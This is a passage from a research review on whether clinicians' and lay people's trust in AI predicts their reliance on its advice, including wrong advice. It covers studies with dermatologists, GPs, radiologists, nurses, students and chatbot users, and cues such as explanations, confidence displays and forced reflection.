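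## Other experiments with clinicians

Other experiments with clinicians give the dermatologist result only weak support. Most measured an attitude to AI, or trust in the system participants had just used, rather than a general disposition to trust technology. The two studies with broader questions found no clear effect, but both were small.

### Nurses and physicians judging written cases

*Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) recruited 59 registered nurses and 9 physicians through a paid online panel. Each participant read 21 short cases, each with a diagnosis and recommendation that the researchers had drafted using ChatGPT. Ten of the recommendations were right and 11 were deliberately wrong. Participants accepted or rejected each one and rated their trust in it. They then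 learned whether it had been right, and gained or lost ten points.

The participants accepted 374 of the 748 wrong recommendations (50 per cent) and 568 of the 680 right ones (84 per cent). Half the participants had only 45 seconds per case and sometimes ran out of time. The researchers counted the 50 missing decisions as rejections; without them, the acceptance rates are 52 and 87 per cent.

These participants accepted far more right advice than wrong, whereas the dermatologists' switching rates gave no sign that they could tell the two apart. But the results are not comparable, because Choudhury and colleagues did not ask for a diagnosis before showing the recommendation. A nurse who accepted a recommendation, right or wrong, might have reached the same diagnosis without it. The acceptance rate for wrong advice also depends on how plausible the researchers made the wrong answers.

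Participants rated each recommendation from 1 to 7 on how much they trusted it, how transparent it seemed and how likely they were to act on it. The trust score was the average of these three ratings. Wrong recommendations scored 0.77 points lower than right ones (95 per cent confidence interval 0.51 to 1.04), even though participants rated them before learning which were wrong. Choudhury and colleagues conclude that people may trust wrong advice less and still accept it.

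Trust and behaviour may match more closely than that conclusion suggests. In the study's statistical model, a nurse with average attitudes and no more than ten years' experience rated her trust in a right recommendation on an easier case at about 4.8, and in a wrong one at about 4.0. The middle of the scale is 4, so she was undecided about the wrong advice, which would be consistent with accepting it half the time. The researchers did not test whether participants' trust in a recommendation predicted whether they accepted it.

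The experiment tested whether participants' earlier attitudes predicted their trust in the AI's recommendations. Before the cases, participants answered the same three trust questions about AI in general and rated their agreement with "I would like to use AI in my clinical practice" from 1 to 5. Each additional point of baseline trust in AI was associated with only 0.072 points more trust in each recommendation (−0.114 to 0.259), while each additional point of intention to use AI was associated with 0.391 points more (0.110 to 0.672).

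The result for baseline trust fits poorly with the claim that a disposition to trust technology produces trust in a particular system. Among the dermatologists, each extra point of disposition was associated with about half a point more trust in the program, roughly twice the upper limit in this experiment. Trust in AI should, if anything, predict trust in an AI's recommendations better than a general tendency to trust technology does.

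However, baseline trust and intention overlap, because one of the baseline trust questions is about how likely the participant is to act on AI advice. The model estimates the effect of each with the other held constant, so the estimate for baseline trust excludes any effect the two share. If trusting AI makes people want to use it, holding intention constant also removes part of the effect of trust. Attitudes to AI did matter by these estimates. A participant one standard deviation above average on both measures would trust each recommendation 0.57 points more than an average participant, which is about three-quarters of the gap in trust between right and wrong advice.

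With only 68 people, the study also cannot show that intention matters more than baseline trust. An increase of one standard deviation in intention was associated with 0.45 points more trust, and the confidence interval for the same increase in baseline trust extended to 0.42 points. The association with intention was clear among participants with the time limit (0.619), but among the others the estimate was 0.236 and the interval included zero. The two groups also read different cases, so the time limit may not explain the difference.

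Feedback may also have weakened the influence of baseline trust. Participants learned after every case whether the AI had been right, and it was wrong more than half the time. Hoff and Bashir argue that what people bring to a system matters less as they get to know it, so baseline trust might have influenced the first few ratings and then faded. Analyzing the early cases alone could check this. The dermatologists had no such feedback while they worked.

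Neither baseline trust nor intention clearly changed the gap in trust between right and wrong recommendations. This fits the gullibility prediction, but a study of this size could easily miss a moderate difference in discernment.

The experiment therefore gives some reason to doubt that a general attitude toward technology leads to trust in a particular system, and it did not test whether such trust leads to reliance. It is also uncertain how far the results apply to doctors, because nurses do not usually make all of these diagnoses themselves and the researchers did not verify participants' professions.

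### Medical students with advice from ChatGPT

In an experiment on overtreatment, medical students who reported more trust in AI were more likely to change their answers toward its advice. Wang, Wei and Xue (2024), in *Overcoming Medical Overuse with AI Assistance*, gave 120 students in Wuhan 20 questions from the question bank for China's medical licensing exam. For each question, the students chose one or two drugs, saw ChatGPT's recommendation with an explanation, and chose again. They were told that ChatGPT was right about 74 per cent of the time.

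The students answered the trust questions after the task, and many of the questions were about AI in healthcare, such as whether it gives accurate results. The score therefore measures an attitude to AI that the session could have influenced. Each additional point on the trust score was associated with an increase of 8.6 percentage points (standard error 3.5) in the share of answers that a student actively changed to match the advice.

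This measure of adoption has a serious flaw. If a student's first answer matched the AI's and the student kept it, Wang and colleagues counted that as not adopting the advice. Such cases made up 93 per cent of all "non-adoption". A student could therefore score high on adoption simply by starting with answers that differed from the AI's, and students who trusted AI more may have started with worse answers. The analysis adjusted for ability, but only with a ten-question practice test.

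Wang and colleagues also used a broader measure, which counted every decision as following the AI unless the student kept an answer that the AI had contradicted. On this measure, trust made no detectable difference (0.5 percentage points, standard error 1.1). Reliance could vary little with trust, because when a student's first choice did not include the AI's answer, the second choice included it 91 per cent of the time.

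The students had good reason to follow ChatGPT's advice, since they had averaged only 54 per cent on the practice questions. But the published analysis of trust does not separate right advice from wrong, so it can't show whether more trusting students were more likely to accept ChatGPT's mistakes.

### General practitioners with two kinds of simulated advice

In *Automation bias and prescribing decision support*, which predates the current wave of medical AI, Goddard (2012) asked 26 British general practitioners (GPs) to prescribe for 20 invented patients, before and after seeing computer advice. The advice was wrong 30 per cent of the time. Goddard compared the GPs' self-rated trust in clinical decision support systems generally with their trust in the simulator, which they rated at the end.

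Doctors who trusted decision support in general did not change significantly more answers than the others (z = 0.45), or abandon significantly more right answers after wrong advice (z = 0.26). Those who trusted the simulator changed significantly more answers (z = 2.17). They also abandoned more right answers after wrong advice, but the difference was not significant (z = 1.47).

Goddard's comparison is too crude to establish that trust in a particular system matters and a general attitude does not, although the results suggest it. Of the ten doctors in the group with low general trust, six had said only that they had no experience of such systems. Only eight of the 26 doctors were in the high group on one question and the low group on the other, so the contrast between the two results depends on those eight. The doctors also rated the simulator after using it, so their reliance on it may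 have shaped their trust, as with the dermatologists.

Micocci, Borsci and colleagues (2021), in *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*, came closer to measuring propensity to trust technology. Before the task, they asked 50 GPs three questions about their overall attitude to trusting innovations in medical devices. The GPs then diagnosed ten skin lesions and chose a management plan for each, before and after seeing the output of a fictitious AI that was right about eight lesions and wrong about two.

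Only five GPs qualified as "resilient" to the wrong diagnoses on an index based on signal detection theory. They were more confident in dermatology than the other GPs and more likely to regularly use a dermatoscope, a handheld magnifier for examining skin. Micocci and colleagues list predisposition to trust among several characteristics that showed only "moderate tendencies", and give no figures for it. With five doctors in one group and two wrong cases per doctor, the study could have detected only a very large effect.

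Both experiments recorded answers before and after the advice, which allows a rough comparison with the dermatologists.

| Experiment | Participants | Wrong answers corrected after right advice | Right answers lost after wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Küper and colleagues | 223 dermatologists | 10% | 14% |
| Goddard | 26 GPs | about 38% | about 34% |
| Micocci and colleagues | 50 GPs | about 38% | about 52% |

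The figures for the GPs are estimates from published totals. Goddard assigned right and wrong advice at random, so the estimate assumes doctors' first answers were equally accurate in both cases. The figures for Micocci and colleagues are net changes in the number of right answers, so the true switching rates may be somewhat higher.

The GPs followed advice far more often than the dermatologists did, but correct advice was not much more influential than wrong advice in any of the three experiments. When the AI called a malignant lesion benign, the share of GPs who chose a correct management plan fell from 76 to 46 per cent.

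### Who follows wrong advice repeatedly

In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) showed eight chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine. Each X-ray came with a suggested diagnosis, and two of the suggestions were wrong. Twenty-eight per cent of the radiologists and 42 per cent of the other physicians gave the wrong diagnosis in both of those cases.

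The researchers told some participants that the advice came from an AI and others that it came from an experienced radiologist. The stated source made no significant difference to their accuracy. Radiologists rated the advice as poorer when they thought it came from an AI, but they were no better at rejecting it when it was wrong. Participants' general attitude to AI, which they reported after reviewing the cases, did not predict who followed the wrong advice.

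The absence of a predictor is not very surprising, because a trait can predict who follows wrong advice only if the same people do so repeatedly. The radiologists were right about half the time when the advice was wrong. If each had had an even chance in both cases, 25 per cent would have been wrong twice, which is close to the actual 28 per cent. The published percentages imply a correlation of only about 0.12 between a radiologist's results in the two cases. Luck, which a questionnaire cannot predict, could therefore explain most of the difference between the physicians whom Gaube and colleagues call susceptible and the rest. Lasting differences may exist, but two cases per person are too few to find them.

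### Attitudes in the wider literature

Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, reviewed 45 studies published up to May 2025, each with at least 30 clinicians. They conclude that clinicians' attitudes to AI consistently predict whether they accept its recommendations, citing 10 of the 11 studies that measured these attitudes.

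The review classifies only four of its 11 studies as measuring trust in AI, so the evidence for this is weaker than the number of studies suggests. The others measured clinicians' confidence in their own ability, or inferred clinicians' attitudes from how they treated advice labelled as AI and advice labelled as human. Jackson and colleagues describe a link between attitudes to AI and clinicians' decisions in four studies, and no link in a fifth.

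The review's only result on trust in technology comes from Küper and colleagues' dermatologists, so the review does not provide independent support for that result. The review also wrongly describes all 11 studies as measuring attitudes before clinicians used the AI. In at least two of the studies, those of the dermatologists and of Gaube and colleagues' physicians, participants answered the relevant questions afterwards.

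None of the 11 studies tested whether attitudes affected performance. This is a large gap, because following more advice can raise or lower accuracy. Only two of the 45 studies took place in real clinical settings, and only one tracked clinicians' decisions over time.

A larger review, *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026), found a similar shortage of evidence on how trust relates to behaviour. Of the 140 studies it examined, 57 measured trust. Forty-one of these used self-reports, 17 observed behaviour, and some did both. Only six measured whether trust matched the quality of the AI. Strong and colleagues conclude that this literature can't show how far clinicians' stated trust differs from their reliance, or in which direction.

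### Expertise as a rival explanation

Researchers have studied expertise much more than attitudes. It appears in 34 of the 45 studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, and they report these results:

| Outcome | Studies | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Performance with AI | 17 | Similar gains for experts and non-experts in 9; larger gains for non-experts in 6; larger gains for experts in 2 |
| Attitude to the AI | 5 | Experts trusted it less or found it less helpful in 4; no relationship in 1 |
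| Following the AI's advice | 10 | Experts followed it less in 5; no clear relationship in 5 |

Two studies also found that experts were less likely to follow wrong advice. Jackson and colleagues suggest that experts' lower trust may be roughly appropriate, because they have less to gain from the AI. But resisting wrong advice doesn't by itself show better judgment, since the more experienced dermatologists in Küper and colleagues' study also ignored more correct advice.

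*Augmentation or erosion?*, a narrative review, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all right, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Wrong suggestions cut the accuracy of inexperienced radiologists from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent, and that of very experienced ones from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent. The two groups were almost equally accurate without wrong suggestions, so skill at reading mammograms does not obviously explain why the inexperienced group's accuracy fell further. The experienced radiologists might have been better at spotting errors, or they might have paid less attention to the suggestions throughout.

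Choudhury and colleagues found some evidence that more experienced and more self-confident participants better distinguished right recommendations from wrong ones. The gap in trust between right and wrong recommendations was 0.70 points wider among participants with more than ten years' experience than among the others, and 0.36 points wider for each extra point of general self-confidence. These results were exploratory, came from a model with many interactions, and concern ratings rather than decisions. Baseline trust in AI was not linked to discernment in the same sample.

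Experience could also explain part of any link between disposition and reliance. In Goddard's experiment, doctors with more years in practice changed fewer answers (a correlation of −0.61). To separate the two effects, researchers would need to include both measures in the same analysis, with enough clinicians who are experienced but trusting, or inexperienced but sceptical.

### Conversation with a language model

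Only three of the 45 studies in Jackson and colleagues' review used large language models, the type of AI behind ChatGPT. In one of these, by Goh and colleagues, access to a chatbot did not improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, even though the chatbot alone did better than the physicians. The dermatologists also gained little from a system that was more accurate than they were.

*Augmentation or erosion?* raises the opposite concern, that fluent and confident text may make people accept wrong advice more readily than a bare label or number would. None of the studies the review identified had tested this directly.

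The experiments by Choudhury and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues used text from ChatGPT that participants could only read, and neither measured participants' propensity to trust technology. A clinician talking with a chatbot can ask for its reasons, mention a symptom missing from its answer or request another diagnosis. Her propensity to trust technology might affect how she questions the chatbot as well as whether she accepts its first answer. A sceptic might ask more questions and uncover a mistake, or might stop using the chatbot before getting a useful answer.

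## Experiments outside medicine

Before the dermatologist study, Küper and Krämer ran a similar experiment (*Psychological traits and appropriate reliance*, 2024) in which 250 lay people assigned artworks to art periods with advice from an AI. Propensity to trust technology predicted trust in the AI, and trust affected reliance, as Küper and colleagues later found among dermatologists. Affinity for technology and control beliefs also predicted trust among the lay people, but neither was a significant predictor among the dermatologists.

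### Paintings and skin lesions

Küper and colleagues attribute the difference to expertise. People who cannot tell a Baroque painting from a Rococo one have little to go on except their feelings about technology, whereas dermatologists can compare the AI's rating with what they see in the lesion. Dermatologists' general attitudes toward technology should therefore matter less.

This is plausible, but it doesn't explain why propensity to trust technology kept its influence. That propensity is the most general of the three attitudes, so expertise should have weakened its influence too.

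The two results may not conflict, because a study of 223 people would by chance fail to detect a true correlation of 0.13 about half the time. The dermatologists had also volunteered for a study of AI, so their liking for technology may have varied less than the lay people's did, and a narrow range of scores weakens any correlation. Lower stakes are a less convincing explanation, because no patient depended on the dermatologists' answers either.

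Researchers could test the expertise explanation by giving the same dermatologists both tasks. If affinity for technology predicted their trust in the art program but not in the skin program, expertise would be the likely reason. If it predicted trust in neither program, the difference between the samples would be the more likely explanation.

### Trust that follows a system's reliability

The main evidence that being more trusting can help comes from airport security. Pop, Shrewsbury and Durso (2015), in *Individual Differences in the Calibration of Trust in Automation*, had 225 people search 200 X-ray images of luggage for weapons, with an automated aid whose reliability varied. Compared with other participants, people who expected automation to be trustworthy raised their trust more when the aid improved and lowered it more when the aid got worse. This is what Lee and See had suggested.

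The reason seems to be how people explain errors. In an earlier thesis on the same task, with 176 participants, Pop (2013) found that people with high expectations blamed the aid's errors on the situation rather than the aid. If the aid misses a knife in a crowded suitcase, a screener who blames the clutter learns something about when the aid fails, which she can use on the next bag and would not learn by deciding that the aid is useless. When Pop and colleagues manipulated how participants explained the errors, the difference between people with high and low expectations disappeared.

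That manipulation makes the explanation more convincing than a mediation analysis alone would. It also counts against a simpler account, in which people with low expectations had no room to lower their ratings because they started near the bottom of the scale. But a doctor who blames the situation for every mistake, such as a poor image, might never trust the program less, however often it fails.

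The result is compatible with the finding that more trusting dermatologists follow more wrong advice, because a person can keep track of a system's reliability without being able to spot its errors. Suppose two screeners each see 100 pieces of advice from an aid that is 90 per cent reliable, then 100 more after its reliability has dropped to 60 per cent. Neither can tell which pieces are wrong, but one adjusts to the drop, following 90 per cent of the advice at first and 60 per cent later, while the other follows 75 per cent throughout.

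| Screener | Advice followed, aid 90% reliable | Advice followed, aid 60% reliable | Right advice followed overall | Wrong advice followed overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusts to reliability | 90% | 60% | 78% (117 of 150) | 66% (33 of 50) |
| Does not adjust | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

Within each half of the session, the first screener follows right and wrong advice equally often, and in the half when the aid is more accurate, she accepts nine of its ten mistakes. She seems more discerning over the whole session because she follows more advice when more of it is right.

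The dermatologists could not show this sensitivity, because their AI's accuracy did not change in any way they could have learned about. In a hospital, a program may become less accurate after a software update or with a new camera. Trusting clinicians might then adjust sooner than sceptics, if they find out about the errors.

### Before and after experience

A disposition should matter most while people know little about a system, as Hoff and Bashir argue. In *The more you know*, a study of automated driving, Kraus and colleagues (2019) draw on Merritt and Ilgen (2008) to describe early trust in a new technology as vague, unstable and quick to change with new information. It stabilises with use. This suggests that information about the system's performance matters, not simply time spent with it. After 24 lesions without feedback, a dermatologist knew little more about the AI's accuracy than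 when she started, so her disposition may have kept its influence throughout the session.

Personal characteristics can still matter after a lot of feedback. Chung and Yang (2024), in *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics*, asked 130 people, aged 23 on average, to look for threats in drone images while steering a cursor with a joystick. An automated detector announced "Danger" or "Clear" at the start of each of 100 trials. Participants could accept the announcement or take time away from steering to check the images. After each trial, they learned whether the detector had been right and then rated their trust in it.

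The ratings fell into three patterns. "Bayesian decision makers" adjusted their trust in a fairly orderly way as evidence accumulated, "oscillators" had trust that swung widely, and "disbelievers" had very low trust. The disbelievers tended to be more neurotic and to expect little benefit from the technology (low performance expectancy). They were also the least likely to follow the detector without checking. Chung and Yang measured 28 characteristics, and seven differed significantly between the groups, when about one would by chance. Personality therefore probably has some connection with these patterns, although any one of the seven differences could be a false positive.

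The experiment also shows why a single trust score can be a poor guide to behaviour. In the version where the detector was 62 per cent reliable, only 8 of its 44 "Danger" alerts were right (18 per cent), but 54 of its 56 "Clear" signals were (96 per cent). A sensible participant would have accepted "Clear" and checked "Danger", but she would have had no good way to decide whether to report high or low trust in the detector. The same problem arises with a skin program that seldom misses a melanoma but often raises false alarms, because a dermatologist has good reason to accept its "benign" readings more readily than its "malignant" ones.

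### How strongly trust predicts reliance

If trust explains why some people follow wrong advice, people who report more trust should rely on systems more, and some experiments find that they do. In Drzakowski's simulation of airport screening, with 253 undergraduates, trust in an automatic screener had a significant effect on whether students used it and whether they monitored it for errors.

*The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) reviewed studies of the correlation between trust in automation and reliance on it, which the paper calls dependence. The average correlation across people was "quite low", and the paper concluded that people who trust automation more do not necessarily rely on it more. The correlation of 0.24 among the dermatologists is therefore not unusual. *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (Patton,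 2023) lists other influences on reliance, including the system's accuracy, the difficulty of the task and earlier experience with the system.

A well-known paper, *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Trust in Automation* (2016), combined results from dozens of experiments and correlational studies on what makes people trust automation. It does not estimate how much that trust changes what they do.

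A low correlation across people limits how well a questionnaire can predict which clinicians will follow wrong advice. Changing someone's trust could still have an effect. People also differ in skill, caution and workload, and these differences can hide the influence of trust when researchers compare one person with another.

### Who checks a chatbot's answer

Participants in the experiments with dermatologists and screeners could check the machine's advice only against their own judgment, whereas people who use a chatbot can usually consult other sources. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) asked 199 people six factual questions, such as which South American country has the second-highest plant biodiversity. Each question appeared with a chatbot's answer, which was wrong half the time. Participants could question the chatbot further or consult any other source,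 while a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

Whether participants checked the chatbot's answers was mostly a matter of personal habit. Eighty-two visited ordinary websites for all six questions, and 63 did so for none. The correctness of the chatbot's answers had no detectable effect on whether people checked them. In written comments, 115 people said they checked only under certain conditions, but according to the records, only 54 visited websites for some questions and not for others.

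Participants who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to visit an ordinary website. By a rough conversion of the published model, an average participant visited one for somewhat more than half of the questions, and a participant whose trust was a standard deviation higher did so for a little over a third. Trusting participants were also less likely to consult other AI tools, but more likely to ask the chatbot that had given the answer further questions.

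More trusting participants agreed with the chatbot more often, whether it was right or wrong. Each additional standard deviation of trust multiplied the odds of agreeing with a right answer by 1.7 and with a wrong one by 2.0, a difference well within chance. Trust had no significant relationship with overall accuracy, because the losses from accepting wrong answers offset the gains from accepting right ones. As with the dermatologists, more trusting people seem to have a lower threshold for accepting advice, rather than being better or worse at telling right advice from wrong.

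Chatbot literacy, meaning familiarity with AI terms and ideas, had a different pattern. More literate participants were more accurate when the chatbot was wrong, and not significantly less accurate when it was right. But they did not check more often or clearly agree less with wrong answers. Their advantage may have come mainly from choosing better among the three remaining options after rejecting the chatbot's.

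These results are about trust in chatbots, which is narrower than propensity to trust technology. Participants rated their trust after the task, as the dermatologists did. Frequent chatbot users reported more trust (r = 0.33), so some of it was probably learned. The sample may also understate reliance, because Yazan and colleagues excluded people who agreed with the chatbot every time and finished in under five minutes.

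The number of ordinary websites that participants visited did not predict their accuracy, although less checking would normally be expected to cause more mistakes. Yazan and colleagues had deliberately chosen questions on which online sources conflict. A doctor may learn more from a second look through a dermatoscope than these participants learned from a second website. If so, a trusting doctor who skips that look would be more likely to make mistakes as a result.

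### Assistants that are repeatedly wrong

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, found that whether people stop following an assistant that keeps making mistakes depends on whether anyone tells them about the mistakes. In the first three experiments, students answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with a chatbot that argued for an answer the researchers had assigned. The chatbot was right in all of the first four conversations for some students and wrong in all four for others. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the student. The table shows how often students adopted its answer in that last conversation.

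| Experiment | Final question | Feedback after each conversation | Chatbot right four times | Chatbot wrong four times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One the student was unsure about | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| 2 | One the student was unsure about | No | 90% | 89% |
| 3 | One the student had answered correctly and confidently | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| 3 | One the student had answered correctly and confidently | No | 38% | 48% |

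Students who received feedback relied much less on the chatbot that had misled them, but its record made no significant difference to how much the other students relied on it. The third experiment is the most convincing because it randomly assigned students to receive feedback or not, and because the chatbot was always wrong in the final conversation. Nearly half of the students who had already heard four wrong answers, without being told they were wrong, gave up a correct answer they had been about 95 per cent sure of.

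Some students had noticed that something was wrong. In the second experiment, students rated the always-wrong chatbot as incorrect more often than the always-right one, but they followed both equally. In the first experiment, students given feedback rated the bad chatbot's reliability at only 2.5 out of 7 but still adopted its answer 61 per cent of the time. Both results show high reliance despite low trust.

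Reliance also started high. In a fourth experiment, with adults recruited online, people who disagreed with a chatbot in their first conversation adopted its answer 83 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for a human adviser. A good record raised the chatbot's figure little if at all. Jones and colleagues conclude that people trust chatbots at first and lose that trust only when they see evidence of errors.

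By contrast, the dermatologists abandoned only 14 per cent of their correct answers after wrong advice. Their expertise may partly explain this, but so may the form of the advice. In the third experiment, some students saw only a one-line message with the answer, much as the dermatologists saw only a rating on a slider. Without feedback, 16 to 19 per cent of these students gave up their correct answer, close to the dermatologists' rate. Over the whole experiment, wrong advice succeeded in the final round 42 per cent of the time when given in conversation and 17 per cent of the time when given as a one-line message. The dermatologists' response to a rating may therefore be a poor guide to how they would respond to a chatbot that gives arguments for its answer.

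Jones and colleagues compared students on several characteristics, but not on propensity to trust technology. Students who scored one standard deviation higher on need for cognition, the enjoyment of hard thinking, adopted the chatbot's answer about 4 percentage points less often. This fits Küper and colleagues' suggestion that the trait might matter more when a system gives explanations. The evidence is modest, since need for cognition was one of ten subscales and the association narrowly missed significance after correction for the number of tests.

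Students who rated themselves as more expert in a subject were no harder to persuade, but only 3 per cent of the ratings were "advanced", so this is weak evidence about a dermatologist with 20 years of practice. Confidence on the particular question mattered more. Among people who were only 50 per cent confident in their first answer, the chatbot was about as persuasive when wrong as when right. At 90 per cent confidence, it was about 17 percentage points less persuasive when wrong. People could tell good arguments from bad ones to some extent, but only when they already felt confident. Similarly, confident dermatologists were less likely to give up right answers.

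### From lay people to clinicians

Lay participants are a reasonable model for clinicians only in cases that clinicians cannot judge well themselves. Few people know which country has the most forest per head, but a dermatologist can inspect a mole and may find the diagnosis obvious. Most of these experiments include no questions that their participants would find that easy. The comparison is closer when the condition is rare or when a GP is assessing a skin lesion.

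The low stakes in these experiments make the results harder to apply to clinicians, who could be either more or less susceptible to wrong advice. Yazan and colleagues paid ten pence a question, and Jones and colleagues paid nothing for accuracy. A doctor who might miss a cancer has more reason to check, but each check takes time from the patients still waiting. Jones and colleagues also instructed their chatbots to argue for wrong answers as persuasively as possible, which medical software would not normally do.

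The most important difference is feedback. Chung and Yang's participants learned the correct answer within seconds on each of a hundred trials. A dermatologist waits days for a biopsy result and gets one only for the lesions she biopsies, so she learns about the program's false alarms much sooner than about the cancers it misses. If she readily adjusts her trust to the evidence, as Pop and colleagues' trusting screeners did, she would be adjusting it to a biased sample of the program's errors, and she might learn to discount its warnings while still accepting its judgment that a lesion is benign.

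## Cues that might help trusting users spot bad advice

Küper and colleagues recommend designing diagnostic software for different kinds of doctor. Doctors who readily trust technology, especially inexperienced ones, need extra information to help them tell good advice from bad. Experienced doctors need reasons to reconsider their first answers. Both groups need cues, meaning information or prompts that help users judge the advice, such as a confidence score, an explanation or a forced pause.

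Küper and colleagues did not test any cues in their experiment. Every dermatologist saw the same kind of bare rating, so the results suggest a problem but do not show what would solve it. They also analysed experience and propensity to trust in separate models, which cannot show whether a doctor who is both trusting and inexperienced faces an extra risk.

Giving cues to trusting doctors makes sense only if these doctors follow wrong advice more often than others do, if they pay attention to the cues, and if the cues help them tell good advice from bad instead of just making them less willing to accept any advice. The dermatologists' results modestly support the first condition. Evidence on whether cues work, and whether trusting people use them, has to come from other studies.

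### Explanations

Küper and colleagues suggest that explanations could help experienced doctors reconsider, but acknowledge the evidence is mixed. They cite a study by Chanda and colleagues in which AI support made clinicians more accurate, but adding explanations did not improve their accuracy further.

The review by Jackson and colleagues found 13 studies that compared clinicians' performance with and without explanations. Performance was better with explanations in five, no different in six and worse in two. In three studies, explanations persuaded clinicians to accept more of the AI's mistakes.

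Two of those three studies are also among the five that found better performance overall. This can happen when the AI is usually right, because accepting more of its advice, both right and wrong, then raises average performance. A hospital that looked only at the average could choose explanations to protect trusting doctors from wrong advice and instead make them more likely to follow it.

Some explanations do expose errors. In two other studies in the review, clinicians trusted the AI less when it explained wrong advice. The effort of checking may account for part of the difference. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes five experiments, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the task unaided. For example, a program might highlight the part of a photograph that led it to call a mole malignant. A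 dermatologist can see the mistake at a glance if the program highlighted a pen mark on the skin, but if it highlighted the mole and misjudged it, she has to make the diagnosis herself to find the mistake.

Explanations may also help experts more than the inexperienced users whom Küper and colleagues most want to protect. In a chest X-ray study in Jackson and colleagues' review, explanations helped experts when the AI was uncertain, but did not help non-experts. An explanation is a poor cue for inexperienced users if it takes expertise to evaluate.

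### Confidence displays

A confidence score helps a user spot errors only if it tends to be lower when the advice is wrong, which was not true of the ratings the dermatologists saw.

Even a well-calibrated confidence score is a weaker cue than it might seem. Suppose a program's scores are spread evenly between 50 and 95 per cent, and each score matches how often advice with that score is right. A dermatologist who rejected all advice in the lower half of that range would reject 70 per cent of the wrong advice, but also 42 per cent of the right advice. To do much better, she would have to combine the score with her own reading of the lesion.

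Jackson and colleagues found only two studies that showed clinicians how certain the AI was. In one, on electrocardiograms, the display improved diagnosis overall, but clinicians did worse when the AI was highly certain. In *Cognitive Performance Under AI Advice*, a study of decision-making in organisations, participants who received wrong advice were right 45.1 per cent of the time when the AI expressed low confidence and 40.4 per cent when it expressed high confidence. The interaction between confidence and correctness was not significant (p = 0.066), and the questions differed between the two conditions, so some may have been harder. People may also pay little attention to the AI's stated confidence. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), an experiment on answering questions with AI help, confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched to the AI's answer, and the quality of its explanation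 mattered more.

The best result for a confidence cue with doctors comes from a randomised trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 72 physicians six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, having put serious errors into three of the recommendations. The control group saw only the recommendations. The treatment group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, and an accuracy rating and coloured traffic light for each recommendation. The ratings were averages from three other language models. Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than the control group (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

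This is encouraging, but the gain may not mean that physicians got better at telling good advice from bad. Half the recommendations were wrong, so a cue that only made physicians more suspicious could also have raised their scores. The errors were also planted deliberately, and other models may catch such errors more easily than a language model's own mistakes, which they might make too. The average gain doesn't show whether the cues helped trusting physicians more than sceptical ones.

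### Forced reflection

Designers can also add steps that make users stop and think before they accept advice. These steps, known as cognitive forcing functions, began in medicine and aviation, with checklists and "diagnostic time-outs". A system might require users to wait, to give their own answer first, or to explain why the AI could be wrong.

*AI Watchdog* concludes that, in one-off decisions, these steps reduce overreliance more reliably than explanations do. It also describes a study in which three kinds of forced reflection did not reduce the influence of AI recommendations on 373 people judging the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. The steps worked least well for participants low in need for cognition.

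The dermatologists all rated each lesion before seeing the AI's rating, which is one form of forced reflection. Wrong advice still overturned 14 per cent of their right answers. None of them saw the AI's rating first, so the experiment can't show how much this reflection helped.

Research on the order of advice gives little reason to think that having users answer before they see the advice is enough. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* compared showing the AI's advice immediately with three designs that made people look at the faces first. None of the three significantly improved overall performance. In one, people received advice only if they asked for it. Those who asked followed the advice, right or wrong, more often than people who saw it automatically, probably because they asked when they were unsure. Those who didn't ask avoided the AI's mistakes but missed its corrections.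 One medical study in Jackson and colleagues' review found better performance when clinicians saw the AI's advice before making their own assessment.

### Outcomes that contradict the AI

Doctors might not need a special cue if they could see what happened to their patients. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this with 105 physicians in one experiment and 118 in another. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half the patients as having high sensitivity to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. The physician decided whether to treat each patient and then learned whether the patient had recovered.

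The labels were meaningless because the drug worked equally well for both groups. In the first experiment, 70 per cent of patients recovered with the drug and 20 per cent without it, an effectiveness of 50 on the researchers' scale. In the second, 70 per cent recovered with or without it, so the drug had no effect.

| Experiment | AI's label | Patients treated | Physicians' average rating of the drug (0 to 100) | Correct rating |
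|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful drug | High sensitivity | 89% | 69.5 | 50 |
| Useful drug | Low sensitivity | 56% | 51.0 | 50 |
| Useless drug | High sensitivity | 78% | 67.6 | 0 |
| Useless drug | Low sensitivity | 37% | 47.2 | 0 |

The physicians had the information they needed to find the AI's error. In the second experiment, the average physician left about 25 patients untreated and saw about 18 of them recover anyway. But physicians could not tell from any single patient that the AI was wrong, because a "highly sensitive" patient might fail to recover for other reasons. They had to remember four recovery rates and compare them. The students who received feedback in Jones and colleagues' experiments had an easier task, because the feedback came directly after each conversation.

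Outcome data might therefore work better as a cue if the software tallied the outcomes and displayed the comparison. Vinas and colleagues did not test this, and none of the 45 studies in Jackson and colleagues' review gave clinicians feedback on their performance.

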